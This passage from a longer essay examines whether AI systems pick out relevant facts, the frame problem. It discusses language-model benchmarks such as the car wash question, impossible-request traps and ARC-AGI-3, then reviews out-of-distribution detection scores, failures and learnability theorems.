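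Shakeri distinguishes uncertainty from ambiguity. A model can be 60% confident in one interpretation and 40% in another while both rest on the same mistaken view of the situation. A landing system might be very sure of the runway's corners when the question is whether to land. But Shakeri offers his account as an interpretation of what kind of thing these systems are, not as a rival to the usual causal explanations such as distribution shift, so it cannot predict which systems will fail to step back, or when. He also doesn't show that only anxiety could make a system step back. The landing system needs a mismatch that changes its behaviour, and that might come from a routine check or from a second model that disagrees with it. Shakeri accepts that people often fail to step back too, and claims only that they are able to.

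Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, draw a more testable conclusion from Heidegger. In a transformer, they argue, words relate only to other words, without the sense of time, mood and concern that anchors human understanding. They also argue that the architecture has no option to "suspend, defer, or abstain", so it must produce a fluent falsehood when it lacks a basis for an answer. This confuses producing a token with making a claim. A transformer has to output some token, but that token can be the first word of "I don't know" or a marker that ends the reply. Whether it does so depends largely on training. Ackermann and Emanuilov themselves say that developers often reward complete answers over hesitant ones. Developers can correct that fault without changing the architecture.

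Ackermann and Emanuilov give the example of asking a model to explain how Aristotle's lessons from Galileo influenced his philosophy. The model may offer an explanation, although Aristotle died nearly nineteen centuries before Galileo was born. Yet the same model will often give the correct dates when asked when each of them lived. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge that the latest models are less likely to make this mistake. When a model does make it, it has kept the relevant information through training but fails to use it, just as Dennett's first robot failed to use the fact about the bomb in its memory.

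## Whether language models pick out what is relevant

To find lapses like the one about Aristotle and Galileo, some researchers ask a language model directly which facts it would ignore. Others leave the decisive fact unstated, or put the model into a game without telling it the rules.

### Sorting ten facts about a city

Oka based a test directly on the frame problem. The model plays a city guide and receives ten facts, including an old café, a broken-down car, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, delays at the railway station, and mimosa in bloom in a park. A user wants to go to the library, and the model has to separate the facts that affect the route from those it can ignore, then choose a route. The prompt then adds that there is construction on the way, that the path near the café has closed, and that the user also wants to take a train to a museum afterwards. The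 train trip makes the station delays relevant, though they did not affect the walk to the library.

Each of the 13 models answered five times, each time in a new session. A grader gave up to 10 points for each of six qualities, such as selecting relevant information, adapting to the news and explaining the decision clearly, so the maximum was 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. No small open model averaged more than 28, and several scored close to zero.

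These scores are rough. GPT-4o was the only grader and also one of the models under test. Oka hid the models' names, but a grader may still favour answers written like its own. The prompt contains no map, so no route could be correct, and the points for finding the best one must depend on how reasonable the answer sounds. Part of the score probably reflects whether a model answers the question at all. The small model Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.4 in its basic version and 27.8 after its developers trained it to follow instructions.

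A good answer shows that a model can apply common sense to a short list and revise its judgement when it gets new information, which Dennett's R1 could not have done. But someone had already chosen ten facts about the city and told the model to sort them, and even R2D1 could have labelled ten facts before the bomb went off. The answer also doesn't show whether the model would think of the train delays while helping someone plan a day out.

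### Keeping track of what an action changes

Other tests are closer to McCarthy and Hayes's original problem. They give a model a starting state and a series of actions, and it has to work out what is true at the end. *ActionReasoningBench* (2024) does this in eight domains. The models tested were moderately good at tracking the state and the direct effects of actions, but did worse when a question involved numbers or combined several skills. They had most trouble with indirect effects, such as a suitcase springing open when someone undoes its last lock. GPT-4o solved none of these questions, and o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before answering, solved 18.4%.

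*ProRAC* (2025) has language models work out the new state after each action, which makes their mistakes easier to classify. The models sometimes changed an object that the action did not affect, or left one unchanged that the action should have changed. They also updated some of the affected objects but missed others, or ignored an action's preconditions. *ProRAC* connects these errors with the frame, ramification and qualification problems.

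A language model needs no frame axioms because it has no axioms, but it also has no law of inertia to guarantee that things stay as they are. It has learned from text that they usually do, and it sometimes gets this wrong. If someone paints box A and moves it to the garden, a program with Reiter's axioms will never conclude that box B has changed colour, provided the axioms are right. A language model probably won't either, but nothing rules it out.

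Both papers tested models that later models have far surpassed, so their results are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes models make than of how often current models make them. An agent can also avoid much of this bookkeeping by writing a small program to track the state.

### A car wash 100 metres away

In early 2026, several leading models answered a simple question wrongly. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. This requirement is unstated, and the short distance would normally be a good reason to walk.

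Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the question to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different additions to the prompt, 20 times each:

| Added to the question | Answers that recommended driving |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0% |
| A role for the model to play | 0% |
| Details of the user's car and where it is parked | 30% |
| An instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result | 85% |
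| Both the details and the instruction | 95% |
| All of these together | 100% |

The instruction helped much more than the extra facts about the car. Jo attributes this to the order the instruction imposes. The model has to state what the user is trying to do before it recommends anything, which, on Jo's account, makes the need for the car explicit. If so, the model already had the knowledge it needed, as R1 did.

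The remedy worked much less well inside longer prompts. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the test on the next model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the instruction alone, the model recommended driving in 100 out of 100 tries. When the same instruction was part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in products, it did so in none of 20 tries with one such prompt and 6 of 20 with another. With the second prompt, seven answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those recommended driving. The counts are small, and a program scored the answers by looking for set phrases, but the results suggest that a model can mention the decisive fact without acting on it.

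*The Model Says Walk* (2026) looks more closely at how models weigh the distance. It measures a model's preference as

s = ln(P(walk) / P(drive)),

so a positive score favours walking. Six of the seven models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2, which is odds of about 9 to 1, to 13.8, which is about a million to 1. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving every time.

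The test then varied the distance, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where the distance really should matter. A model that had ruled out walking to the car wash would prefer driving equally strongly at any distance. None of the models did. Their preference changed with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the car wash only lowered it by a roughly constant amount c:

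s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee shop(d) − c.

Across models, c ranged from 2.0 to 10.1. As an invented example, suppose that c = 3 and a model's score for walking 100 metres to a coffee shop is 8. Its score for walking the same distance to the car wash is then 5, so it recommends walking. If the distance is three kilometres and the coffee shop's score falls to −2, the car wash's score is −5. The model then correctly recommends driving to the car wash, but it would also recommend driving to the coffee shop.

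So the purpose of the trip did affect these models' answers, but only as one consideration weighed against the distance, when it should have made the distance irrelevant. The same pattern appeared in questions about prices and about carrying a heavy purchase, although in those questions c was usually large enough to give the right answer at every value tested. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has ruled out an irrelevant fact, because the fact may still be influencing the model and a more extreme value could bring the mistake back.

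### Recognising the catch and carrying on

One question can become famous enough for developers to train on it, so a larger set is more useful. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work as described, and hid the reason among numbers that make each request look like a calculation. For instance, someone wants to carry water in a slotted spoon, use a lighter 50 metres under water, fill a battery-electric car at a petrol station, or pay with a photograph of banknotes. A model passes if it points out the problem and declines to produce a plan.

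The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided 54.8% of the traps. GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%, and eight models avoided fewer than 30%. The models did worse as the number of irrelevant figures in a request increased. These percentages don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected and rewrote requests until a strong model failed on them. A similar process would also find questions that people get wrong.

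The models often recognised the trap but complied with the request anyway. GLM-5.1 avoided 27% of the traps, and in another 44% of cases it mentioned the problem but still complied. In those cases it registered the problem without judging that it mattered, which is especially odd because it had put the problem into words.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary common sense but that the wording of the task suppresses it. To support this, they took cases where four of the models had recognised the trap but complied anyway, and asked again without the distracting task. More than 90% of the answers were then correct. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the models had already mentioned the problem in those cases. The experiment does not show what they knew in the cases where they never mentioned it, which made up 31% of all requests even for Claude Opus 4.7.

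A short reminder at the start of the prompt helped a good deal, much as "Don't be blind" helped Luchins's subjects. Wu and colleagues tested reminders on two models and found that a general instruction to check that the task was feasible worked better than a fixed procedure that required the model to state first whether it was feasible. They suggest that models following the procedure sometimes made a routine statement and then ignored it. This is a problem for using a checklist to solve the relevance problem, since an agent can fill in every line without using the answers.

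Different models also failed on different traps. Claude Opus 4.7 did better than GPT-5.5 on traps about rules (63% against 46%), which include recognising that a photograph of money is not money, but worse on traps where a tool lacked a property it needed (30% against 53%). A second model could therefore catch some of the first one's mistakes. The weaker open models' mistakes overlapped more, so pairing two of them would help less.

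### Easy questions, every time

The newest models in these studies came out in April 2026, so *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is a better guide to current models. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). An original question qualified only if at least one of five models from earlier in the year got it wrong at least once in four tries.

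The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and the variants in a family, these models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. The lowest consistency score among all 18 models was below 20%.

Much of this drop is simple arithmetic. A model with a 97% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, will get four in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. The drop is still informative, because it would have been much smaller if each model's errors had all come from a few families it always got wrong. The top five models succeeded at least once in every family, so their remaining mistakes are occasional failures at things they can do, rather than failures on a particular topic that a user could learn to avoid.

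Not all of these errors are failures of relevance. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and miscounting mugs is different from overlooking that a car has to be at the car wash. Longer reasoning helped much less on the visual questions than on text questions. That fits the argument that reasoning alone cannot restore what a representation has dropped, although the scores don't show whether the models lost the detail or kept it but didn't use it.

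### Games without instructions

All these questions are about familiar things such as cars, spoons and mugs. To test how models handle new situations, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, built a set of small video games called ARC-AGI-3. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and allows a few actions, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, but not how the game works or what counts as winning. The games use no words or familiar symbols, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

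This comes much closer to Wheeler's between-context problem than the list of ten facts did. The player has to find out which shapes are objects, which of them respond to its actions, and which it can ignore as decoration. The developers checked that each game differed from existing video games and from the others in the set, and kept most of them private so that nobody could train on them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation included it only if at least two of them finished every level.

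The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a fairly good human player takes h actions to complete a level and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is

min(1.15, (h / a)²).

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a model that matches the person's efficiency on the first level and completes no others scores 1/15, or about 7%. A total below 1% therefore means that a model made almost no progress.

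| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score when the games came out. The July figure is from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues), and the September figures are from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize). *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the foundation's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives the score for Claude Fable 5.2.

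In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning, and condenses it when the conversation gets long. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with this change. One possible reason is that a model relying on notes has to predict which details will be relevant on later levels, and any detail it leaves out is lost. But the adapted setup also means the model doesn't have to repeat earlier reasoning, and the scores alone don't show how much each of these contributed.

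ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It did so partly by writing each game's rules in a compact notation of its own, which it used to track the state and plan its moves. Designers of logic-based programs had to choose which properties to represent, but the model made that choice itself, for games that nobody had described to it. At least for games built from objects, simple geometry and basic physics, a network evidently can generalise as people do without the needs, emotions and vulnerable body like ours that the Dreyfus brothers suspected it would require.

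Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive but says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. The novelty in these games is certainly mild. Nothing changes while the player thinks, and a wrong move usually does little more than reduce efficiency. A grid with a handful of possible actions also contains far fewer things to overlook than an airport.

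The range of a model's competence can also depend on the software around it. Zeng and colleagues built software that makes a model write its theory of a game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. On the easier public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% without this software and 95% with it, using the same weights. Earlier software of this general type was less dependable. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Either result would have been hard to predict from the model's scores without the software.

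### Succeeding in a new situation and expecting to fail

Language models now pick out what matters in a very wide range of situations, and they improved greatly during 2026. This doesn't show that they can tell when they will miss something relevant. The lack of instructions in an ARC-AGI-3 game makes it obvious to a player that the situation is new, so it makes sense to explore before trying to win. The car wash question has no such sign, because it looks like any other question about a short trip, and most of those can be answered from the distance alone.

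Two agents can succeed equally often but differ in how well they foresee their failures. Suppose each would get 97 out of 100 tasks right, so that a benchmark reporting only accuracy would score both at 97%, and each may hand five tasks to a person. An agent that hands over the three tasks it would have got wrong, plus two others, makes no mistakes. If the other agent picks its five at random, it will make about three mistakes in the remaining 95.

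People could try to make up for this by finding failures in advance, but that gets harder as agents improve. If an agent fails on 3% of tasks, about 100 random tests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails on 0.1%, reaching the same chance takes about 3,000, and finding one failure may not help much in predicting the next.

Some mistakes also go unnoticed after they are made. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it is compatible with a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, where reaching the next level shows the player that it has found the right goal. An agent asked to tidy up a set of files can misunderstand the request and still finish the job without meeting any obstacle, and the user may not look at the result for weeks.

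## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An agent can hand over the right tasks only if something warns it that it is likely to fail. For image classifiers, engineers have mostly tried to provide this warning through out-of-distribution detection, which checks whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. The methods are fairly simple and some of their theoretical limits are known, so they are a good test of whether a system can flag an important change that nobody specified in advance.

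### A score and a threshold

A detector computes a score s(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold t. If higher scores mean more familiar inputs, the system accepts x when s(x) ≥ t and flags it otherwise. Engineers can choose t using only familiar inputs, for instance so that 95% of them pass.

To measure how good a detector is, researchers mix familiar inputs with a collection of unfamiliar ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random familiar input x scores higher than a random unfamiliar input x′, with ties counting as half:

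AUROC = P(s(x) > s(x′)) + ½ P(s(x) = s(x′)).

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank inputs backwards. Researchers also report the false-positive rate at 95% acceptance (FPR@95), the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

Suppose a detector has an FPR@95 of 39%, and 100 out of 10,000 images are unfamiliar. It catches 61 of those and misses 39. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar images, which is 495, so only about one in nine flagged images is unfamiliar.

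A detector's AUROC depends on the unfamiliar inputs used to test it, so these need to be chosen carefully. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, reports a detector for scanned documents that scored 0.326, far worse than guessing. The test used memos as the unfamiliar documents, but the network had trained on memos and the detector's familiar examples included them, so the detector correctly rated them as familiar. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC on memos rose to 0.911.

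### Confidence, distance and likelihood

The simplest score is the network's confidence in its own answer. A classifier computes a number z_c, called a logit, for each label c, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(c | x) = e^(z_c) / Σ_k e^(z_k), and s(x) = max_c p(c | x).

If a network for cats and dogs computes a logit of 5 for cat and 1 for dog, its confidence is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.98. Logits of 1 and −3 give the same confidence, although both logits are lower. Some detectors therefore use the largest logit instead of the confidence.

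Other detectors measure how far an input's representation is from those of the training examples. Let e(x) be the representation just before the output layer, μ_c the average representation of training examples in class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much representations usually vary around those averages. The Mahalanobis score is

s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

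The matrix Σ⁻¹ divides each squared difference by the usual variance in that direction. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25, and an input differs from the nearest class average by 2 in each. Its squared distance is 4/4 + 4/0.25 = 17, and 16 of that comes from the feature that varies less. The formula therefore gives more weight to differences that were rare in training.

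Likelihood scores come from a generative model, which learns to produce new examples like its training data. Many such models can compute the probability (or probability density) p_θ(x) of an input, and the score is its logarithm, log p_θ(x). This seems the most direct method, since the training distribution should rarely produce an unfamiliar input.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs by how likely a model rates them can fail badly in practice. In *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022), a model trained on pictures of clothing separated them perfectly from photographs of animals and vehicles, but its AUROC against handwritten digits was 0.165, meaning it usually rated a digit as more likely than a piece of clothing. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* attributes a similar failure to models learning which neighbouring pixels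 go together instead of what the picture shows.

### Dogs among the cats

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these failures have a common cause. Confidence measures how sure the network is about which of its labels to give, and distance measures how unusual the input's representation is. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution, so they doubt that small improvements to the scores will solve the problem.

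In their clearest example, a standard image network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of test images correctly. Its representations of dogs, which were not in the training data, overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the three training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had required the network to tell cats from vehicles, but not from other animals.

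A low score like this could mean that the network discarded the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so no detector could recover it from the network's representation, or that the detector failed to use it. To tell which explanation holds in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar representations. Even the oracle made mistakes on difficult datasets. Li and colleagues call its remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a non-linear classifier might do better.

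Much of the other error came from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in the representation that best revealed a given collection of unfamiliar images, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. Suppose, for example, that a representation has 768 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar inputs are unusual in only one of them, by 4 standard deviations. A distance score that uses only this feature has an AUROC of about 0.995. With all 768 features, the AUROC drops to about 0.61, because the average squared distance is 768 for familiar inputs and 784 for unfamiliar ones, while the standard deviation within each group is about 40.

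Selecting features this way requires examples of what the detector is supposed to find, and the selection does not carry over to other kinds of input. The 32 directions that worked best for one collection of new objects made the score worse at detecting textures and wildlife.

Balachandran found a similar gap in 19 settings with correctly chosen test data. A linear reader given labels for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs separated them with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such labels did as well. The gap was small for memos (0.985 against 0.937 for the Mahalanobis score) but large for messages from a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware (0.88 against at most 0.60). The network represented the newsgroup messages differently from familiar inputs, but the detectors gave the difference too little weight.

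### Confident mistakes and some remedies

A network's confidence can be high on unfamiliar inputs and low on familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, had as much confidence on pictures of striped textures as on familiar photographs. Their confidence was often low on ordinary ImageNet photographs that showed several objects, because more than one label was right. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar collections, using the maximum probability to detect unfamiliar inputs gave an average FPR@95 of 66.5%.

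One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to add a label for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It was then good at applying this label to bottles and cans, but not to hamsters and mice, which were more like the classes it knew.

Outlier exposure instead trains the network to be unsure about a broad collection of other images. If ℓ measures the error, f(x) is the network's output and u gives every label the same probability, training minimises

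average of ℓ(f(x), y) over training examples + α × average of ℓ(f(x′), u) over outliers,

where α sets how much the outliers count. This improved the detection of most new kinds of image but not of handwritten digits, probably because digits look so unlike natural photographs. As with the extra label, someone has to choose examples that are similar enough to the surprises the system will meet.

A third approach uses several networks that fit the training data equally well and treats disagreement between them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues object that the networks agree more as training data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar. In their test, which varied only the last layer, detection got worse with more training data.

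This objection doesn't cover every case, because disagreement can reveal a feature that never appeared in training. In the earlier example of a landing network that computes r = p + bm, the weight b kept its starting value if no training image contained white paint. Two networks with b = 0.3 and b = −0.2 would compute r = 0.47 and r = 0.02 for the closed runway, and training them on more unpainted runways would not make them agree. But if paint had varied harmlessly in training, every network would have learned b = 0, and they would all agree about the closed runway. Disagreement therefore can't reveal a feature that all the networks have learned to ignore.

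### When a better model is a worse detector

Perfecting a generative model need not help either, according to Li and colleagues. In their example, familiar values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar values from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The model is also normal with variance 1, and its mean μ is adjustable, so its score is

s(x) = −(x − μ)² / 2 + a constant.

With μ = 0, the model fits the familiar values perfectly and ranks values by how close they are to 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving μ very far to the left makes the fit terrible but raises the AUROC to 0.921, because the model now ranks lower values as more familiar and nearly all the unfamiliar values are on the right. The perfect model does worse because it gives −2 and 2 the same score.

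The bad model wins only because its error happens to point in a useful direction. If the unfamiliar values had a mean of −2, the perfect model would still score 0.855, while the bad one would score 0.079. The best score compares both distributions:

log (p_out(x) / p_in(x)) = 2x − 2,

where p_in and p_out are the densities of familiar and unfamiliar values. A higher result means that x is more likely to be unfamiliar. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend ratios like this as a principled method and not just a fix for density scores. But nobody can compute the ratio without assuming something about p_out.

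Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, had earlier attributed these failures to errors in the models. The two normal distributions overlap, so a value of 1 could come from either. By contrast, a collection of animals and vehicles would presumably never include a house number, so a perfect model would give the house number a probability of zero, lower than for any familiar picture.

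Zhang and colleagues show that a tiny error could explain the failures. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar pictures and 100 unfamiliar ones, and a model mistakenly moves 0.01% of its total probability from the familiar pictures to the unfamiliar ones, split evenly. Each unfamiliar picture then has a probability of one in a million, and each familiar one has slightly less. The model would produce an unfamiliar picture only about once in 10,000 tries, yet it would rate all 100 as more likely than anything it was trained on.

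The two accounts fit different cases, but under both, the landing system needs more than a perfect model of its training distribution. If that distribution contains only runways in service, a perfect model gives the closed runway a probability of zero. It also gives zero to an open runway with a new type of fire engine parked beside it, if the distribution contains no such vehicle. The crew needs an alarm only for the closed runway.

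### What a detector can guarantee

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no single score can detect every kind of unfamiliar data. A score reduces an input with many parts to one number, so several different inputs usually get the same score. An unfamiliar distribution can therefore contain different inputs from the familiar one yet produce each score equally often. Any threshold then accepts the same share of inputs from both, and the detector does no better than guessing.

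The paper's example uses pairs of numbers (x₁, x₂) from two independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density of a pair depends only on its distance from (0, 0). Flipping the sign of x₂ whenever the two numbers have opposite signs creates a new distribution in which the signs always match. The flips don't change any distances, so the likelihood score has an AUROC of only 0.5. A score that treats pairs with matching signs as suspicious would reach 0.75, but if the flips made the signs always differ instead, the same score would fall to 0.25.

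This proof does not establish how much a detector could learn from plenty of familiar data under reasonable assumptions. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a set of permitted pairs of distributions, one familiar and one unfamiliar. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on familiar data, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error for every permitted pair as the data grow. They prove that detection is not learnable if all pairs are permitted, because familiar and unfamiliar data may then overlap, and any rule for the overlap will be wrong for some pairs.

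Fang and colleagues find an exact condition for when detection is learnable, assuming that inputs are bounded and there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions. Detection is learnable if and only if, for each familiar distribution, a single classifier can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error on the familiar data and on every permitted kind of unfamiliar data at once. They conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector.

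Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that an algorithm is not guaranteed to learn to tell familiar from unfamiliar inputs even if the two never coincide. This holds even if the algorithm may use any classifier and there is no limit on how much data it uses before stopping. Any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. An algorithm that accepts an input it has not seen risks accepting one that is unfamiliar under some of these pairs, but if it rejects every unseen input to avoid that risk, it rejects too many familiar ones.

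Garov and Chaudhuri's positive results need a further assumption, such as a known gap τ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. No input within τ of a training example can then be unfamiliar, so a detector can accept those inputs and flag the rest. For example, if the training temperatures are 18.2, 18.9 and 19.5 degrees and τ is 0.5, it accepts everything from 17.7 to 20.0. With more examples, it accepts more of the familiar range and still no unfamiliar inputs. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known maximum size, Garov and Chaudhuri can say in advance how many examples are enough. They prove similar results for distributions whose density changes smoothly.

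### Where the assumption about relevance enters

The guarantee depends on how one measures distance. Suppose that a cross on the runway changes the brightness of 500 pixels by 0.5 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a different cloud changes 200,000 pixels by 0.2 each. The distance between two images, pixel by pixel, is the square root of the summed squared changes:

cross: √(500 × 0.5²) ≈ 11
cloud: √(200,000 × 0.2²) ≈ 89

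The detector is guaranteed to flag the closed runway only if τ is less than 11, but it will then also flag any cloud pattern that does not closely match one in the training data. A measure that gave more weight to runway markings than to the sky would need far fewer training images. But whoever chose that measure would already have decided that markings matter more than clouds.

Li and colleagues illustrate the same assumption with a model trained on a thousand breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If the model learns how common each breed is, and there are as many dogs as cats overall, it will rate a typical dog as a hundred times less likely than a typical cat. These ratings are useless for detecting other animals. A model that recorded only "dog" or "cat" would do better. They point out that every new input differs from the training data in some way, and the user must decide which differences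 count.

Fodor showed something similar with fridgeons. The rule that inputs near the training data are safe is reliable only with the right measure of distance, just as the default that most things stay the same is reliable only with the right properties. In both cases, the formal method works only once someone has supplied a standard of relevance from outside it.

The parallel is limited because a detector does a fixed calculation, so it faces only the epistemological part of the frame problem and will not run out of time as R2D1 did. The theorems also concern whether a system that learns from familiar data alone, and judges one input at a time, can be guaranteed to detect every permitted kind of unfamiliar data. They do not show that detectors must do badly on the unfamiliar inputs that actually occur, or that an agent could not look again.

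### How much detectors have improved

Networks trained on more varied data detect unfamiliar images much better. Li and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images of objects that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The largest-logit score had an FPR@95 of 80% with a medium-sized network trained only on ImageNet, and 45% with a very large network pretrained on images from the internet. On textures, the FPR@95 fell from 54% to 34%. Even with the large network, the linear oracle had an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

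Some of the gain may come from networks having already seen the supposedly unfamiliar objects. Li and colleagues found a sharp improvement in networks whose pretraining data included the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn. This overlap makes the benchmark less informative about new situations, although the broader training still helps in practice.

Better scores also help. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) add an input's representation to those of a class and measure how much more varied the class becomes. A familiar image adds little variety. Their score combines the results for the most probable classes, and sometimes subtracts a similar measure for the whole training set. The table gives the FPR@95 for this score and three others, averaged over three networks trained on ImageNet. The test collections range from new objects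 that closely resemble the training classes (SSB-Hard) to more obviously different images.

| Score | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum probability | 81% | 65% | 41% | 59% | 52% | 60% |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 89% | 62% | 41% | 28% | 47% | 53% |
| Improved Mahalanobis score | 83% | 50% | 19% | 42% | 32% | 45% |
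| Vendi Novelty Score | 76% | 47% | 13% | 30% | 29% | 39% |

The average improved by a third over plain confidence. On SSB-Hard, though, even the best score accepted three quarters of the unfamiliar images. Distance to the nearest training examples was the best of the four scores on textures and the worst on SSB-Hard, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that different kinds of novelty show up in different features.

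Engineers may still be able to choose a detector sensibly without knowing what kind of novel input to expect. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the best type of score depends on how far the new images are from the old ones and on the geometry of the network's representation, such as how tightly each class clusters. From measurements of that geometry alone, they predicted a shortlist of suitable detectors for a new type of network. Compared with always using the strongest single detector, using the best one on the shortlist reduced the performance gap to the best available detector by 55–80%. Engineers would still have to choose from the shortlist, and they could not tell from the measurements what kind of novel input will arrive.

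### Predicting errors instead of novelty

Some researchers think detecting novelty is the wrong aim, because users care whether an answer is wrong, not whether the input is new. Guérin and colleagues' network classified most of their brightened photographs correctly, although the photographs were unfamiliar. A detector that flagged them all would have discarded many correct answers.

One of Li and colleagues' own results looks less alarming from this point of view. They tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A test based on the model's confidence scores accepted about 95% of sentence pairs from a new source, image captions. That is the rate to expect if the scores did not distinguish captions from the training data at all. But the same three answers apply to captions, so the model may have judged many of the pairs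 correctly, and accepting those would be the right decision.

Confidence is also a more suitable score for detecting a classifier's mistakes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple scores computed from the output probabilities detected them best, for both types of network they tested. A network that is unsure which label to give is more likely to give the wrong one. Li and colleagues are right that this uncertainty differs from novelty, but the user often needs to know about it.

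Engineers can measure how well a score predicts errors only where they know the right answers. A score that predicts past errors may fail in a situation that produces a new kind, so predicting errors depends on familiar conditions too. Engineers also have to define errors suitably. If the landing network traces the closed runway perfectly, a system that predicts errors in the outline should raise no alarm. To catch the danger, engineers would have to predict errors in the whole landing system, including the decision to land.

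### Ignoring harmless changes and flagging harmful ones

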